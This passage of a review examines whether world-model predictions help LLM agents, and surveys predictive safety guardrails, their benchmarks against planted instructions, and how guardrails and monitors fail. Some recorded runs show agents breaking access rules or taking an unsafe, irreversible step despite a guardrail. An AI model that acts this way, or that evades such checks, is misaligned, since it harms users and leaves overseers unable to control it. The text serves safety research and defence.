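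| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six models did worse with the simulator, and the two that improved gained only one or two points. The published rates imply 684 tasks per model, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points on each difference. Most of the individual changes could therefore be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the large gain one might expect from perfect predictions.

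Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often. That alone is weak evidence that simulating hurts performance, because agents may call the simulator more on harder tasks. But Qian and colleagues also required agents to simulate before acting, and average success then fell on all four kinds of task. The test's rules may explain part of this drop. As the paper describes them, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real action does, so an agent that simulates more has fewer real actions left.

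Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the agents' failures. Many agents went round in loops or kept replanning without making progress, and others misread the simulation's result. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, which can't reveal a better one. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several candidate actions and comparing them, and training agents to decide when a simulation is worth running.

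In a separate test, agents answering questions about images could use a video generator to simulate what would happen. Five of the nine used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a point. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make better use of a simulator.

Imagine-then-Plan's results fit this explanation. Its agent did much better after reinforcement learning, which let it practise deciding when to look ahead and what to do with the result.

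### Training with the wrong outcomes

Learning to predict might also help an agent that doesn't run a rollout before it acts. The gains from RWML, the training method described earlier, seemed to show this. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether better predictions caused such gains. They trained copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, and changed only the reward:

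- **True outcomes:** the model earns a reward if its prediction is close to what really happened next.
- **Mismatched outcomes:** the program compares the prediction with a real observation from a different record. After the agent opens a fridge, for example, the "correct" answer might describe a desk drawer.
- **Coin flips:** the reward is random and has nothing to do with the prediction.

The mismatched outcomes have the same style and vocabulary as the true ones but don't show what the action did, so comparing the two isolates the value of correct information about the environment. Any improvement that remains with mismatched outcomes must come from something else in the training.

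These are the results on ALFWorld when the agent received a list of permitted actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

True outcomes raised success in one attempt by 26 points. Mismatched outcomes raised it by 23, although they made the model much worse at predicting, and coin flips raised it by 19. The 3-point difference between true and mismatched outcomes is not much larger than the variation of about 2 points that RWML's developers reported between repeated runs.

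Much of the improvement may come from simpler habits, such as producing valid actions and not repeating itself. Before training, the agent failed to produce a valid action in 63% of its steps and repeated itself in 25%. After any of the three kinds of training, steps without a valid action fell to between 14% and 20%, and repetition fell to about 2% or 3%. When the agent had to write its actions without a list to choose from, the model trained on true outcomes did worst, succeeding 9% of the time compared with about 14% for each of the others.

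These results cast doubt on the earlier explanation of RWML's gains, which relied on a control run where rewarding only the correct format helped little. That may be because this type of training learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Once every answer has the right format, the rewards no longer differ and the model stops learning from them, whereas rewards assigned by coin flip keep changing the model.

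Che and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. The agents in their audit didn't compare predicted outcomes before acting, so the audit doesn't show that lookahead is useless.

### Hidden side effects in business software

In business software, the response to an action often leaves out most of what the action changed. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. Their system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are procedures that run automatically when certain records change.

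In one example, an agent has to assign two items, such as laptops, to an employee. Nobody may hold an item that requires a higher security clearance than their own. The employee has clearance level 4 and already holds three items. The agent assigns a fourth, which requires level 4, and the software reports success. But one workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items, and another then takes away the employee's items that require level 4. If the agent now assigns the other item, it breaks the rule without detecting the violation.

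Four leading models from late 2025 attempted 50 such tasks. With ordinary responses from the software, they reached the goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but did so without breaking a constraint in only 2% to 8%. Gupta and colleagues then showed the agents a log of every database change after each action. The agents succeeded without a violation in 14% to 30% of tasks, and each task cost 1.6 to 3 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 4% to 30%, while its cost per task rose from $1.79 to $3.60.

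The log helps an agent respond to side effects, but it arrives too late to prevent them. To do that, the agent would have to predict the changes, and the three models tested on this predicted them poorly. Gupta and colleagues scored each model by dividing the number of changes that appeared in both its prediction and the log by the number that appeared in either. The scores were between 18% and 22%.

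### Learning the rules or reading them

Business rules are stored in the software, so an agent may be able to look them up instead of learning them from past records. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at ServiceNow, compared the two approaches in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* They carried out actions in 64 artificial company systems, logged the results, and fine-tuned three models on those records. They also built a "discovery agent", which searches the current system's rules and records before it predicts.

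Their benchmark, CascadeBench, uses tables and rules that don't appear in the training data. It measures the overlap between predicted and actual changes, as in World of Workflows:

| Model | No access to rules | Finds the rules itself | Receives the relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 10.6% | 21.5% | 50.9% |
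| Qwen-3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, fine-tuned | 12.2% | 12.5% | 41.3% |

The fine-tuned models did far better on systems similar to those in training than on CascadeBench. With the relevant rules in the prompt, Gemma scored 91.6% on similar systems but 41.3% on CascadeBench, 3 points more than without fine-tuning. Qwen-3.6 fell from 82.0% to 40.5%. Fine-tuning helped Qwen-3.5 more on CascadeBench, where it scored about 10 points above its original version with the new rules in the prompt. Without the rules, it did no better than the others.

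Reading the rules has another advantage over learning from a log, because a rule describes what the software will do no matter who takes the action or why. Hidden reasons behind past actions therefore can't distort it.

But learning is still useful when an agent can't read the rules. Access controls may block it, and smaller models may not search reliably, as Gemma's result suggests. On the real ServiceNow system from World of Workflows, with no rules in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the three models' scores from 21–23% to 31–32%. Written rules also don't determine every outcome. If two rules set the same field to different values, the result can depend on the order in which the software runs them. And the shop's agent can't learn from a configuration file whether a restart will fix a particular fault.

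Nair and colleagues scored predictions rather than task completion, so their results don't show how many more tasks an agent would finish if it read the rules.

### When a prediction is worth its cost

A world model's predictions help an agent only if they correct more mistakes than they cause. Suppose the shop's agent has two possible actions, and its first choice is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. A world model flags 70% of the wrong choices and 10% of the right ones, and the agent switches whenever its choice is flagged. This corrects 140 mistakes and creates 80 new ones, so the total falls from 200 to 140. If the agent ignores half of the flags at random, the total falls only to 170.

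The more often an agent's first choice is right, the more accurate a world model must be to improve on it. If the first choice is wrong in only 100 cases, the same world model corrects 70 mistakes but introduces 90 new ones, so the agent would do better without it.

To help an agent choose, a world model must accurately predict the results of the actions the agent is comparing. The Diplomacy models, for example, captured the game's rules but were almost no help in choosing moves when they weren't given the opponents' orders. The agent must also act on the comparison, and many agents failed to do so even with Qian and colleagues' perfect simulator.

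An agent can often open a web page and go back in less than the 14 seconds that Imagine-then-Plan typically needs for a decision, and the real page contains no prediction error. Lookahead is more useful when a real trial is slow or can't be undone. If the shop can copy its service, though, it can try the restart on the copy, and would need a learned model mainly to predict what the copy leaves out, such as how customers respond to the downtime.

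## How far may a predicted consequence decide what an agent does?

A predicted consequence can help rank an agent's options even if the evidence for it is weak. It should block an action, or let one run unsupervised, only if tests have shown that the model gets the effects of that action right. Predictive guardrails have reduced rule violations in several benchmarks, but a guardrail can also reduce violations by stopping the agent from getting much done.

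### How a predictive guardrail works

A predictive guardrail handles each action in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as restarting the database.
2. A world model predicts the consequence, such as the loss of all open orders.
3. A checker, often the same language model, compares the prediction with written rules.
4. The guardrail allows the action, returns it to the agent for revision, or blocks it.

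A reactive guardrail judges an action from the current situation alone. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this isn't enough. An agent setting up a project upgrades the computer's main copy of Python, which fixes the immediate problem but breaks other programs that need the old version.

A prediction can be plausible and still leave out the fact that matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) calls this a "false-safe future", meaning a prediction that supports going ahead when the agent should have asked a person or stopped. For example, "The service restarts within a minute" may be true but omit the lost orders. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, which is the model exploitation described earlier.

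### SafePred

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Its world model is a language model that receives the current screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the likely long-term effect on the task, then lists any rules the action would break. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

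Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. From the OS-Harm benchmark, they used 100 desktop tasks that test for planted instructions or the agent's own misbehaviour, and left out those in which the user asks for something harmful. From WASP, they used 84 website tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail that used the same language model as SafePred:

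| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred raised both safety and task completion, so the agent didn't become safer just by doing less. But the gains may not come from prediction, because SafePred also gives the agent a revised plan. When the guardrails only labeled recorded steps on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The results also depend on a language model's judgment of whether the agent had followed the rules, rather than on a fixed test.

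The results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason to predict consequences. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks, and the agent broke a rule in only three of these without a guardrail. SafePred prevented all three violations. A general safety prompt did too, but with it the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, which is the figure for all 100 tasks. Its other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks focus on immediate violations.

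On OS-Harm, SafePred raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 and average running time from 79 to 233 seconds. A smaller version followed the rules in 94% of these tasks, but Chen and colleagues had trained it on larger models' responses to the same benchmark.

### JANUS and SeerGuard

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called VANGUARD on 75,180 examples from simulated agent runs. A language model simulated the tools, so the agents could attempt dangerous actions without doing harm. VANGUARD first summarizes what is likely to happen, then judges whether the run is safe. In training, half of the reward for a summary depended on how well it matched the rest of the run, and half on whether it led to the right verdict.

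Averaged over four benchmarks, the rate of successful attacks and other unsafe runs was 39.7% without a guardrail, 23.0% with six other defences and 7.1% with VANGUARD. With VANGUARD, the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks on the one benchmark that measured this, the same as without a guardrail.

Xiong and colleagues also tested VANGUARD without the forecast summary. The unsafe rate on three of the benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and completion of harmless tasks fell to 56%. With a summary of the true future, the unsafe rate fell to 5.2%. These results suggest that the forecast helps, although VANGUARD may also do worse without a summary because it learned to judge with one. Early warning was harder, with an unsafe rate of 28.0% when VANGUARD could see only the first quarter of each run.

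SeerGuard, a guardrail for agents that operate a phone, first rejects openly harmful requests. It then predicts the result of each tap or swipe in words and ends the task if the result looks unsafe. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They report weighted scores, from which one can calculate these approximate rates:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
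|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also prevented about a quarter of the two stronger agents' harmless ones. Its world model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people.

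Better prediction of screens didn't guarantee better judgement of risk. In a comparison by Yu, Yuan and colleagues, a model trained only to predict phone screens did slightly better than its base model at prediction but worse at detecting unsafe runs.

### When the guardrail has more control

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings that differed in how much predictions constrained an agent's actions. In the first, the agent had no world model. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and ignore it. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision. Each agent's own language model also served as its world model.

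HarnessAudit, one of the two benchmarks, consists of digital office work with limits on which tools and information the agent may use. Its safety score falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit. Both run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
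| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced checks raised the safety score for all four agents but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's completion by 8 points. Small differences may be noise, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 on safety in three sets of runs without predictions. When other models made the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B, enforced checks raised its safety score by only 3 or 4 points.

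The second benchmark, IS-Bench, uses simulated household tasks. With enforced checks, the share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash. It fell by about one percentage point for each of the other two models.

Optional predictions had little benefit. The agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and in at most 16% of the household tasks. Many agents similarly ignored the perfect simulator described earlier. When agents did ask for a prediction in the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

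With enforced checks, average token use rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the office tasks, a factor of 6.3, and by a factor of 3.2 in the household tasks.

### Missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recorded runs. The models had to predict whether the current action would break a rule, and whether later ones would, up to the sixth action in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks.

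Many models had high accuracy but low recall, the share of real risks that a model catches. This is possible because most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions break a rule. A model that catches 15 of them and raises 10 false alarms is right 95.5% of the time but misses 70% of the risks.

Recall dropped sharply after the first action for several models, although it didn't fall steadily for every model. Later risks are hard to predict partly because they depend on what the agent does next. A model trained on one agent's runs may therefore learn that agent's habits and misjudge the risks of another.

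### Why a guardrail can appear to work

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered what the guardrail and the agent received. In one version, they reversed every risk judgement, so the gate blocked actions it had considered safe and allowed those it had considered risky. In another, they replaced the prediction with the real result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. These are the office-work scores, with safety first and completion second:

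| What the guardrail used | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed guardrail had the highest safety score of the four versions for all three agents. This is probably because most actions are safe, so reversing the judgements blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A high safety score alone can't show that a guardrail recognises danger. Completion rates can help identify guardrails that block too much, and a stricter test would be to compare a guardrail with one that blocks equally often but at random.

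Zhao and colleagues made four other changes that affected only what the agent was told. In one, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text while the gate kept its original judgement. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised safety by 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, it lowered both. These tests show that a guardrail can improve safety without a useful explanation. The gate was still using the prediction to decide what to block, so the tests don't show that the prediction is useless.

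The sandbox results were accurate, but violations continued, partly because testing a single action doesn't show what the agent will do afterwards. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, though, the sandbox raised safety by 10 points over normal predictions without lowering completion, so inaccurate predictions were probably part of the problem for that agent.

One recorded household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action. The agent proposed pouring water near a live power strip, and the guardrail blocked it and suggested switching the strip off. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent again proposed pouring the water. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

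A guardrail that judges single actions well may also do little to make whole tasks safer. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a reactive guardrail that classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. The guardrail was then used in 45 computer tasks with hidden hazards, such as clearing YouTube history without deleting other browsing history. The share of tasks completed unsafely, measured by checking files and settings, fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe.

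### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

A guardrail would deserve more control if its error rate came with a guarantee. *Conformal prediction* provides one by replacing a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes, wide enough to include the real outcome in, say, 90% of cases. The method measures the model's errors on n cases left out of training. To fail in at most a share α of new cases, it uses this error as the margin:

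q = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the shop's model predicts how long a fault will last if nobody restarts the service. The shop has 99 past waits that it didn't use for training, and it accepts a 10% failure rate, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest overrun is 12 minutes, the guardrail adds 12 minutes to each prediction and treats the result as an upper limit.

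The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only if the new cases arise in the same way as the 99 old ones. In the restart example, the engineers mostly waited when a fault was minor, so only 20% of the logged waits involved severe faults. Suppose waits exceed the limit for 2% of minor faults and 42% of severe ones. In the log, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10% of waits exceed the limit, as guaranteed. If an agent waits after every fault, half of its waits involve severe faults, and 22% exceed the limit.

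An analyst can correct for a change of policy by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were rare in the log. This requires a record of whatever influenced the engineers' choices, which a confounded log lacks. The guarantee also holds only on average, and even in the log the limit fails for 42% of the severe faults, where the shop most needs it.

### Safety filters

Control engineers often use a *safety filter*, which lets an agent act freely until an action would bring the system too close to a limit. The filter then substitutes a safer action. One common rule allows an action only if:

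predicted margin after the action − e ≥ (1 − k) · current margin

The margin is the distance from the limit, e is the largest possible prediction error, and k is the share of the margin that one action may use up.

Suppose the payment service must always have at least 2 GB of free memory. It now has 6 GB, so the margin is 4 GB. With k = 0.5, at least half of that margin, 2 GB, must remain after the next action. The agent proposes to load a product list into memory, which the model predicts will leave 4.5 GB free, a margin of 2.5 GB. If the prediction can be wrong by at most 0.3 GB, the margin will be at least 2.2 GB, and the filter allows the action. If the error could be 1 GB, the margin could fall to 1.5 GB, and the filter rejects it.

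The guarantee holds only if e bounds the model's error for every state and action the filter might allow. Suppose engineers loaded the list only when colleagues told them traffic would be light. Loading it always used about 1.5 GB, and the model was never wrong by more than 0.3 GB. During a sale, loading it uses 4.5 GB and leaves 1.5 GB free, which is below the limit. The filter would still allow it, because the log contains no sign of the larger error. The pessimism described earlier can fail for the same reason.

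A filter also needs a safe alternative that is always available. A robot arm can often stop, but during an outage there may be no safe option.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues. It describes systems with three parts: a world model of how the environment responds, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything else. If feasible, it should err on the side of caution.

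The main objection is that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. A verifier could correctly prove that an agent keeps to its rules in a model that is wrong about restarts. If the model was learned from a confounded log, its errors carry over into the proof. Writing the specification is also difficult, because the guarantee does not cover any harm that the specification leaves out.

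Rare harms make the model hard to check. Suppose the specification allows a restart to lose open orders at most once in 1,000 times. To support the claim that restarts stay within this limit with 95% confidence from data alone, the shop would need about 3,000 restarts without a loss, under the conditions in which the agent will act.

The proposal allows a set of world models instead of just one, which is a partial answer. A verifier could check the agent against every model compatible with the shop's log. The guarantee would then be true but weak, because it would establish only that restarting after every fault fixes at least 29% of faults, when the true figure is 70%. The approach is probably more useful where the verifier can read the relevant rules directly, as in the business software described earlier.

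Each of the three methods replaces trust in a prediction with trust in an assumption:

| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption that a confounded or shifted log breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The real outcome is in the set at a chosen rate | New cases arise in the same way as the test cases |
| Safety filter | The system stays within its limits | The error limit holds for every action the filter allows |
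| Guaranteed Safe AI | The system meets the specification in the world model | The world model covers the real effects of the agent's actions |

### A scale of authority

None of the studies above tests how much authority a prediction should have at each level of evidence. The scale below is an inference from their results and from the earlier findings about logs:

| Authority | Can the consequences be undone? | Coverage in the log | Tests of the action's effects | Sandbox or staged trial |
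|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank options | Not required, because something else decides | Some cases of each action, with gaps marked | Useful but not essential | Use the ranking to choose what to try first |
| Warn a person | Not required, because the person decides | Enough cases to estimate the false alarm rate | The model catches known harms in deliberate tests | Attach the result of a trial run if there is one |
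| Block | Refusing must be safe or easy to reverse | Many cases of both the action and its alternative | The model gets the difference between the two right | Test some blocked actions to find false alarms |
| Execute alone | Yes, and quickly | Many cases in similar conditions | Randomised real cases support the prediction | Start small and expand only if the results are good |

**Ranking** needs the least evidence because a mistake doesn't lead directly to an action. A wrong ranking can still do harm if people simply take the first option. The confounded model would rank waiting above restarting every time, so the person who decides should also see how the model was tested.

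Warnings are useful only if people keep reading them. In one of SeerGuard's tests, its world model received complete records of 102 unsafe and 102 safe runs. The published rates imply that it flagged 81 of the unsafe runs and 41 of the safe ones. If only one run in 100 were unsafe, the same rates would produce about 8 correct warnings and 400 false alarms per 1,000 runs, and an engineer would soon stop checking them.

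Blocking an action also has consequences, even when it seems cautious. A guardrail that used the confounded model to block any action predicted to lower the chance of recovery would block every restart, and the shop would fix fewer faults than its engineers do now. Blocking makes most sense when the action could do lasting harm and delaying it would do little harm, as with deleting a database.

**Acting alone** requires the strongest evidence because nobody checks the decision. In the shop example, restarts could qualify after the 180 randomised cases described earlier, but only if losing open orders isn't a serious risk. A trial of that size can easily miss a rare loss. Switching to the spare server wouldn't qualify because the engineers have tried it only twice.

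A prediction of safety also shouldn't cancel other checks. In one of Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, an agent was about to submit a formal report, a step it described as irreversible. It asked for a prediction, received a risk score of zero and submitted the report. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. It seems sensible, though this is again an inference, to let a prediction add restrictions but not remove them.

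If an agent can run an action in a sandbox, the sandbox result should usually replace the prediction. A staged trial on the real system can help with whatever the sandbox leaves out. For example, if the shop runs twenty instances of the payment service, the agent can restart one, watch it for ten minutes, and restart the others only if it recovers. When such tests are available, the world model's role is to suggest which action to try first.

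In some emergencies, an agent can neither run a trial first nor wait safely. If both restarting and waiting could permanently lose orders, blocking the restart is a choice to wait. The agent or engineer then has to compare the two using the best evidence available, but a prediction from an untested model shouldn't override a tested rule.
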